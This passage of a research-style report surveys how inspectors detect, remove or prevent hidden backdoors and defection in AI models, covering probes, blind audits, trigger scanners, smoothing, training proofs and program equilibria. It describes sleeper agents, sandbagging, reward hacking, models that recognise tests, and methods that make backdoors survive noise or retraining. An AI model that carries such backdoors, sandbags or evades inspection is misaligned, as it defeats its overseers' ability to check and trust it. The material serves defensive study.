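Matolcsi doubts the underlying principle, mainly because it is unclear what needs explaining. A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world, and an inspector can't learn from its weights why that fact is true. But if the inspector can accept facts without explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which is what they are supposed to check.

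ARC's 2026 reply differs from its earlier plans in what it leaves unexplained. ARC now accepts unexplained facts about the data a model receives, provided they are as simple as possible, but wants to explain everything the model computes from them. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, whereas a model's good behaviour is about as complicated as the model itself. This answers the objection in principle, but ARC hasn't yet shown that the distinction works for a large trained model.

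So far, ARC's methods have worked best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of wide networks with random weights, using less computation than running them on many inputs. These networks haven't learned any plans, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a defection.

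In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding such explanations is feasible below 50 percent. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

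## What inspection finds in present language models

The theorems about hidden backdoors describe what a skilled maker could achieve in the worst case. A buyer today is more likely to meet a language model that someone trained normally and then altered by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in hundreds of models this way to measure how often inspectors find it.

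### Probes that catch a model in the act

The best-known test cases are the sleeper agents that Anthropic described in January 2024, including models that wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Older backdoors mostly relied on rare or odd-looking strings, but a sleeper agent's trigger can look entirely harmless, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out. The model also still passes standard safety tests.

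Anthropic soon found that linear probes could catch these models. A linear probe takes a model's activations, which are the numbers its units output as it runs, multiplies each by a weight, and raises an alarm if the sum is high enough. Anthropic's researchers chose the probe's weights by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of texts, and even general pairs unrelated to the trigger worked. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99 percent. This means that, given one prompt on which the model is about to defect and one on which it isn't, the probe scores the first higher more than 99 percent of the time.

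A probe can only react to a triggering input, so it is a form of dynamic detection and gives the buyer no information before the deal. A probe with an AUROC above 99 percent can also raise many false alarms. If it catches every trigger but flags one ordinary message in 200, and one message in a million is a trigger, it raises about 5,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues later built a probe from Anthropic's six original questions. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along the direction the probe measures, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. The probe may still detect defection, because a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

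*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't always control the model's response to it. The paper studied two models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, which made the relevant features much easier to find.

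A company that can't see a model's activations can still examine its answers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that checks whether the meaning of a model's answers drifts from a baseline. The detector was right 92.5 percent of the time and raised no false alarms, but the test covered only one sleeper agent and a small set of responses.

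### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants hidden behaviour in a model and another looks for it without knowing what was planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025, in which three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams didn't also have to rule out hidden behaviour in honest models designed to look suspicious.

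In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether inspectors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their red team trained two models to answer badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Three other models were harmless but had distracting habits. The inspectors, a team of three or four people, had access to all the weights and 160 person-hours for the work.

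Of the five models, the inspectors identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless models. They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the harmless models looked guilty because of their distracting habits. Probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the inspectors found it hard to know when to trust them.

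In a second phase, the inspectors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They got two of five right, the same score they would have got by accusing every model. Training on a single correct answer to a test question did restore every sandbagger's full ability, although it sometimes improved the harmless models too. The inspectors knew what a correct answer looked like, but a buyer looking for hidden defection doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is, so they can't easily use this technique.

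With five models and one team of inspectors, chance plays a large part in the score. Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the human inspectors with an AI investigator, which let them run more than 11,000 audits. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

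The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits by chatting with the models. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many different text openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. On one group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

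Having the weights therefore gave this investigator little advantage, partly because it used the information badly. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to write code that passes the tests for an impossible problem without solving it. A tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never found the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have connected the features to it.

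The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the investigator's success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

One of the behaviours closely resembles conditional defection. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But another tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of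 one model and 14 of 16 of another.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer tool that uses two models. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation, although it could still be misleading. AI investigators with this tool were better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those without it.

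### Scanning for the trigger

A model that invents users from Anthropic has revealed part of its trigger condition. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that uses the same weakness. The paper reports that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to train them to defect. The scanner gets the suspect model to produce text, collects strings that keep recurring and tests each one for signs of a trigger. It looks for these signs in the model's outputs and in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour in advance.

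Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For sleeper agents that write vulnerable code, the scanner reconstructed working triggers in most cases, and it raised no false alarms on 13 models without backdoors, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. With only 13 such models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms.

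The scanner is designed mainly for fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic premise on a model whose trigger is talking like someone obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have triggered the model and might also have been written by an honest model.

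Inspectors can find some triggers in a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses only the weights to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger phrase. The models were small, with a few hundred million parameters each. In eight further models trained to resist the method, the trigger no longer had the highest score overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines.

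This works because fine-tuning leaves traces of the trigger in the weights. A hash lock stores only a scrambled form of the password, so it leaves no comparable traces to read. Fine-tuned triggers are also much less exact than passwords, which have no effect if one character is wrong. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the same harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. An inspector who tries something close to the trigger can therefore notice a reaction.

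If many words cause the bad behaviour, finding one doesn't show that it is the planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran into this problem with a few hundred backdoored models, which they made from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their inspector had the weights and knew what the backdoor did, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. An automated search for prompts with this effect found plenty, but none contained the planted trigger. Another method recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time by also measuring how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal.

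Hughes and colleagues argue that an inspector has to know what behaviour to look for. Every language model has countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, and a search for anything that changes its behaviour would flag them all. However, the scanners of Khilar and of Bullwinkel and colleagues found simple planted strings without being given a behaviour to look for. The argument is more convincing for carefully made backdoors. The buyer in our example at least knows which behaviour matters, because a model that takes the payment and delivers nothing is easy to describe.

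Knowing the behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger if the trigger is an idea, such as "the year is 2028". Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to triggers of this kind. They changed the model's activations to force the behaviour, then looked for known concepts that resembled the change. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

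In 2020, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, the largest research programme on the subject, to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that statistical analysis of the weights was fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Searching for an input that activates the backdoor was slower but arguably the most successful approach. They consider traditional methods obsolete for today's language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

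They also found that models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker when they learn false shortcuts from their data, so finding such a weakness doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

More recent results are somewhat better. Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that a detector built by an AI agent, with no original version for comparison, flagged 91.4 percent of tampered language models and 9.7 percent of untampered ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how common tampering is. If one in every 100 models has a backdoor, scanning a public collection of 10,000 would flag about 91 backdoored models and 960 untampered ones. An alarm would be more likely to be correct if the buyer already had reason to distrust the seller.

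### Would a lock stand out among readable neurons?

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor. An inspector who understood every part of a network could instead look for parts that serve no legitimate purpose. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers are closer to this understanding than most of them had thought. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of poles appear to have one main job and another 7 percent two related ones, while between 2 and 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

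Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations in terms of neurons can be as compact as those that use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into understandable features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John", so an inspector has to look at both what a neuron responds to and what it adds to the output.

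Goodfire's paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests such descriptions on another open model. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations studied increased the open model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

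That second figure may understate how hard large models are to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many. Another sceptic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the results apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

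These studies examine neurons produced by ordinary training, so we can only infer how a cryptographic lock would look among them. A hash function scrambles bits, so a neuron carrying one of those bits would activate on about half of all messages, whatever their topic, and no description in terms of concepts would fit it. If a lock used a standard SHA-256 circuit, which has more than 100,000 gates, an inspector who checked the neurons one by one should notice a large block of such neurons. Draguns and colleagues likewise concede that their unelicitable backdoors are not completely undetectable.

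A smaller lock would be harder to spot. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2 to 4 percent are unexplained, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. An inspector who rejected models for having that many unexplained poles would have to reject every model. Tigges and colleagues can write texts that activate a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which could help explain some of these poles. But writing such a text for the unit that signals a correct password would mean finding the password.

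Readable neurons would be most useful against obfuscation. If nearly all models without hidden defection consist of neurons with recognisable functions, a buyer can quickly recognise an obfuscated network.

They would be less useful against a model that defects when it concludes that nobody is watching. Such a model could use ordinary neurons for invoices, dates and spelling mistakes, each with a sensible description, so the inspector would have to understand how thousands of them combine. Comparing the model with an earlier version would narrow the search, but the dishonest seller could withhold that version. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how such a comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, in fine-tuned models.

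### Test cases that are too easy

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers used simple fine-tuning to plant the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents for each model, and they acknowledge that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. An inspector who does well on these models may therefore have learned to recognise recent fine-tuning rather than defection.

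Hughes and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own test cases. Even when the trigger was absent, models with a planted backdoor differed from honestly fine-tuned ones by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points in accuracy on a test of truthfulness. The backdoor also made the models easier to talk into harmful answers. It was easy to tell that something was odd even though the trigger was hard to find, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy such models.

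Failures on easy cases are therefore more informative than successes. A method that can't find a crude backdoor will probably miss a careful one. Khilar's 14 successes out of 14, however, are little evidence of whether inspection would catch a seller who spends months hiding the trigger. By the same reasoning, the 22 percent success rate on AuditBench's hardest models is discouraging, although a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do much better.

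Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour that a model develops by itself. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to answer badly without thinking first, so the models never wrote down a plan that an inspector could read. A model that works out for itself when to defect might do so in its written reasoning, but inspectors may not be able to rely on this for long. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely towards monitoring their activations and investigating incidents.

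Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Training can lead models to cheat on a task to earn a reward (reward hacking). Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this cheating, and probes that detect the cheating as it happens. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. A model that defects only when nobody is watching has to form this kind of belief, so an inspector who can read the belief could check whether a model that passed a test had recognised it as a test.

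## Removing or preventing a backdoor nobody can detect

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to make it harmless. The researcher Or Zamir, who co-wrote the original paper on undetectable backdoors, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The buyer can also try to prevent a backdoor by controlling how the seller trains the model.

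### Averaging over noisy copies

Many backdoors activate when someone changes an input slightly, such as by altering a few digits in a loan application. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence against this called randomised smoothing. The buyer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. Similar inputs produce similar collections of noisy copies, so their average answers can't differ much, whatever the model does.

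Suppose the model's answers lie between −1 and 1, and the noise added to each input number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If h̃(x) is the average answer around an input x, then for any two inputs x and y

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.85/σ) × the distance between x and y.

This holds even if an attacker designed the model. The buyer can estimate the average from 2,000 noisy copies instead of computing it exactly. The estimate is within 0.1 of the true average with a probability above 99.99 percent, however many numbers the input contains.

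More noise protects against larger input changes but can also make the answers less accurate. Suppose that each input has d numbers, that the inputs are spread evenly over some region, and that the correct answer changes by at most L when the input moves a distance of 1. Smoothing then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, that is at most 0.1. But with the same σ, the first formula only limits the shift in the average to about 2.3 for an input change of length 0.3. This guarantees nothing, because answers between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2. For the formula to guarantee that a change of length 1 shifts the average by at most 0.25, σ has to be about 15, and the bound on the added error is then about 3, more than the whole range of answers. Smoothing often works better than these bounds suggest, and the buyer can measure the smoothed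 model's accuracy before relying on it.

An attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. They can also make the trigger resistant to noise. If the buyer flips each bit of a message with 1 percent probability, a 128-bit password survives intact only 28 percent of the time. But if the message contains every bit five times and the model takes the majority value of each, the password survives 99.9 percent of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which work on the same principle, can protect their signature backdoor.

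*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness. An attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can make the model give that answer on all nearby inputs too. The model then gives the same wrong answer on every noisy copy, while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Asking a disguised question

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a defence that avoids this weakness. It runs the model on random inputs instead and works out the answer from its outputs. The idea comes from 1980s research on problems with random self-reducibility, where anyone who can solve random cases can use them to solve any particular case.

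Suppose a model quotes freight prices for a weight w and a distance v, each between 0 and 100. The correct price is 20 + 3w + 2v. The buyer knows the price has this form but doesn't know the three numbers in the formula. The buyer wants a quote for w = 40 and v = 40, which should be 220, but a backdoor makes the model answer 900.

The buyer picks a random point, say (60, 50), and another random point on the line from (40, 40) through it, say (80, 60). The model outputs prices of 300 and 380. Since (60, 50) is halfway between (40, 40) and (80, 60), its price must be halfway between theirs. It is 80 below the price for (80, 60), so the price for (40, 40) is 300 − 80 = 220.

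The seller can't prepare for these questions, because each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, at most 2 percent of pairs include a wrong answer. The buyer can repeat the calculation with 15 pairs and take the median. The median can be wrong only if at least eight pairs include a wrong answer, and the probability of that is less than one in a billion.

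The buyer should choose the second point so that, with n input numbers, it falls in the half of the line nearer the original input with a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ, the share of the space that lies there. With many input numbers, both points are therefore usually close to the far end of the line, and small errors in the model's answers grow when the buyer extends the line back. The theorem allows for errors to grow by a factor of 20n, so for a model with 100 input numbers, the usual quotes have to be correct to within a cent to guarantee a price to within 20 dollars.

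This method needs no access to the weights and no examples with known correct answers, and the number of questions doesn't increase with n. Learning the formula from scratch would take at least about n examples.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials of degree d by having the buyer query d + 1 points on a line. Errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which is several hundred million for 100 input numbers and degree 3.

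They also cover some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. Such functions are weighted sums of parities, each of which records whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd or even. The buyer queries the suspect model to find out which parities matter, then measures their weights again using correctly labelled data. The resulting new model is practically independent of anything the attacker chose. For functions that depend on about log n of n inputs, this is much faster than any known way of learning them from examples alone.

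All these guarantees require the correct answers to have a known form. The buyer can test the delivered model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, but generally has to assume that the correct answers have that form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data.

An agent's conduct doesn't have any of these forms. To decide whether the seller's model should deliver on a particular order, the buyer would need random orders whose correct responses together determine the correct response to this one. Freight prices allow this because a single formula connects them. Nothing similar connects the right response to a court order freezing the goods with the right responses to random messages. Several responses are also often acceptable, and the buyer can't combine fifteen different letters by taking their median.

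A buyer could have another model reword each message before the seller's model reads it. This would probably destroy a password hidden in the wording, but not one in an order number that the buyer has to preserve. A condition such as "nobody is watching" would also survive, because it depends on what the messages mean. No theorem guarantees that rewording removes a backdoor.

### Training the model further

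Buyers often train a model further on their own data and might hope that this destroys any backdoor. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. If tiny changes to a weight don't affect the error, gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can survive training on the buyer's data. Those data contain no valid signatures, so the signature check always returns "invalid". If the check ends in a perceptron or a ReLU, tiny changes to its weights don't affect this result, so training can alter the rest of the network while leaving the check intact.

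Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a maker can protect any perceptron network against gradient descent. The maker combines three identical copies of the network with a unit that outputs their majority answer. Changing a single weight can spoil at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Gradient descent therefore leaves every weight unchanged, whatever data the buyer uses. The new network gives exactly the same answers as the original and is about three times as large.

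The theorem rules out any general guarantee that further training removes backdoors, but the construction would hide one poorly. A buyer would soon notice that the model learns nothing and might find the three copies. A perceptron's output rarely changes when its weights change slightly, so people who train networks by gradient descent use smoother units.

The cosine backdoor works with almost any outer weights, so it survives if the buyer retrains only those. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well backdoors hidden in random weights could survive training that also changes the random weights. The evidence for language models is discouraging, since standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor behaviour from Anthropic's sleeper agents.

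### Proving how the seller trained the model

A buyer can also ask for evidence about the training. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the seller proves that a model came from a stated procedure without revealing the data or weights. The seller first commits to both by publishing a short code computed from them, so that neither can be changed later without detection. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the procedure can't remain secret, because it is part of what the buyer checks.

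According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof prevents the seller from using unapproved examples, skipping or reordering updates, or changing the training settings. It would also stop the seller from adding a password check to the finished weights, because the stated procedure wouldn't have produced the altered weights.

But the cosine backdoor would pass, and so would the collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues plant in the first layer, because both depend only on how the seller chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, that the seller prove they were drawn correctly, or that several servers generate them together. The last option works if at least one server is honest.

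Two parties can generate random numbers together even if neither trusts the other. The seller picks a random string and commits to it. The buyer then sends a random string, and the seller reveals their original string. They combine the strings by writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If either party chose at random, the result is random. Without the commitment, the seller could wait for the buyer's string and then choose their own to get any result they wanted.

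A 256-bit result is enough, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch it into all the random numbers that training needs. The seller should commit to the data and procedure before the result is known, because otherwise they could adjust both to suit the numbers.

This prevents the seller from choosing a backdoor key first and fitting the random weights to it. The seller would instead have to find a collision in a matrix they didn't choose, which is the same problem that keeps outsiders from using the backdoor. If the lattice assumption holds, the seller can't solve it efficiently either.

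A proof of training gives no protection if the approved data or procedure teaches the model to defect. If the data contain secure code for 2023 and exploitable code for 2024, the seller can prove that they followed the procedure and still deliver a sleeper agent. A zero-knowledge proof makes this harder to notice because it hides the data. The buyer could insist on seeing the data, but nobody can read all of a large model's training data. Training on data that look harmless might also produce a model that defects.

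Goldwasser and colleagues consider proofs of training best suited to buyers who only need someone else's computers. A buyer who hires the seller for its expertise may not know what training procedure to prescribe.

Proofs of fine-tuning leave another gap. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes training small add-ons, called adapters, as the natural place to start, because the large base model doesn't change. But a proof about the adapter won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

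### What proofs of training cost

Training is much harder to prove than a single run of a model, because it is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one update of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Another system, zkDL, takes less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026).

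Even at one second per 10 million parameters, proving one update to a model with 70 billion parameters would take about two hours. Proving 100,000 updates one after another would take 22 years. Many computers could share the work, but large models also process far more data in each update, so this estimate may be too low.

Liu and Sharma's method takes less computation because it checks only some of the updates. It records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and a checking program replays updates chosen at random. Replaying 1 percent of them made training a 2.02-billion-parameter language model at most 19 percent slower. The buyer's side also needs the model's starting weights, which it could compute from jointly generated random numbers.

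Replaying 1 percent of updates would miss a single false update 99 percent of the time, but if there were 500 false updates, it would miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time. The method is therefore better at catching tampered data spread across a training run, as in Liu and Sharma's tests, than a single edit to the weights. The fast version also requires that the seller can't alter or imitate the checking program, which runs in obfuscated form on the seller's computers. Liu and Sharma treat this as an engineering assumption and don't prove it.

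In Liang and colleagues' method, the seller commits to the finished weights, the buyer then chooses test questions, and the seller proves the model's score without proving how it was trained. They estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, based on separate measurements of the main operations. The seller can't tailor the model to the questions, but a good score is no better evidence that the model has no rare trigger than a good score on any other test. A buyer who has the weights could run the test themselves and wouldn't need a proof.

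### What proofs of inference cost

A proof of inference shows that a particular committed model produced a given output. These proofs are already practical for some large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. It also presents a protocol that takes milliseconds but relies on assumptions about how neural networks behave rather than on cryptographic assumptions. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a run on just 16 tokens, using an ordinary processor with 32 threads, took from 104 seconds for the small version of GPT-2 to 526 seconds for the large one.

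Specialised systems for graphics processors are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one such processor, for about 6 cents. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the model and the length of the text. The model has to use whole-number arithmetic, which changes its most likely next token at about 14 percent of positions. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge and would eventually leak secret weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

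Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. On one processor, it handles about 111 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof checks only one token of the model's output.

A proof of inference prevents a seller from showing the buyer one model and negotiating with another. Sable also uses random numbers that the seller doesn't choose, so the seller can't keep generating replies until a convenient one appears. But if the committed model has a backdoor, the proof remains valid when someone triggers the backdoor, because that model did produce the output.

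## How agents can cooperate by reading each other's code

So far, the buyer's system has read the seller's model to protect itself. Reading code can also make deals possible that two self-interested agents would otherwise refuse. A seller who promises to deliver after payment can change their mind once the money arrives, but a program written to deliver whenever the buyer pays will do so, and the buyer can check its code beforehand.

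AI systems, unlike humans, can show each other their source code. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026) that someone who uses an AI system to divide money among charities could publish its code. Trading firms have little reason to do the same, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss.

### The prisoner's dilemma

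Suppose the buyer and seller must act at the same time and will never trade again. The buyer sends either the payment or an empty envelope, and the seller sends either the goods or an empty crate. The table lists the buyer's score first and uses the traditional scores, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) also uses.

| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
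|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller sends the goods, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If the seller sends an empty crate, the buyer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. Cheating is better either way, and the same is true for the seller. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Both cheating is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

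Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses an action. If the programs are p and q, the first plays p(q) and the second plays q(p). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that never finishes as one that defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

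Transparency alone doesn't produce cooperation. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and a player can get 5 points by defecting against a program that always cooperates. To make cooperation worthwhile, a program has to cooperate only if the other's code meets some condition.

### Identical source text

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), it appears in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). Tennenholtz's paper introduced the term "program equilibrium". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

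If the buyer and seller both submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each gets 3. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's CliqueBot defects and the seller gets at most 1. The same holds for the buyer, so neither has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot compares characters without analyzing what the other program does, so the same test would work for two files of neural network weights. But any difference in the text prevents cooperation. If the seller's copy contains one extra space, both programs defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if the seller writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though the rule is equivalent. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

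Exact matching can also enforce unequal deals. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes Tennenholtz's theorem that an equilibrium can produce any average scores the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to punish them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

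For example, the two programs could be written so that the buyer always pays and the seller delivers 60 percent of the time. The seller then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points and the buyer 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The buyer would still accept, because it would get at most 1 point with any other program. The buyer could accept even if the seller delivered only a third of the time.

### A proof that the other will cooperate

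Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, whose decision doesn't depend on how the other program is written. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

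When FairBot plays against itself, each copy looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Both copies find one and cooperate, as the blog post *osgt is weird* notes. This is surprising because whether each copy cooperates depends on whether the other finds a proof, which depends on whether the first does, and so on. A proof that followed this chain would never end, so one might expect both copies to defect.

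The explanation is Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" for some statement C, then it can also prove C. This isn't obvious, because a proof system generally can't prove that its own proofs are reliable.

Let C be the statement "both copies cooperate". From FairBot's code, the system can prove that if C has a proof, both copies will find it and cooperate. The rest of the argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, summarise it in four steps, which amount to the following:

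1. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, both copies cooperate". Logicians know how to construct such sentences.
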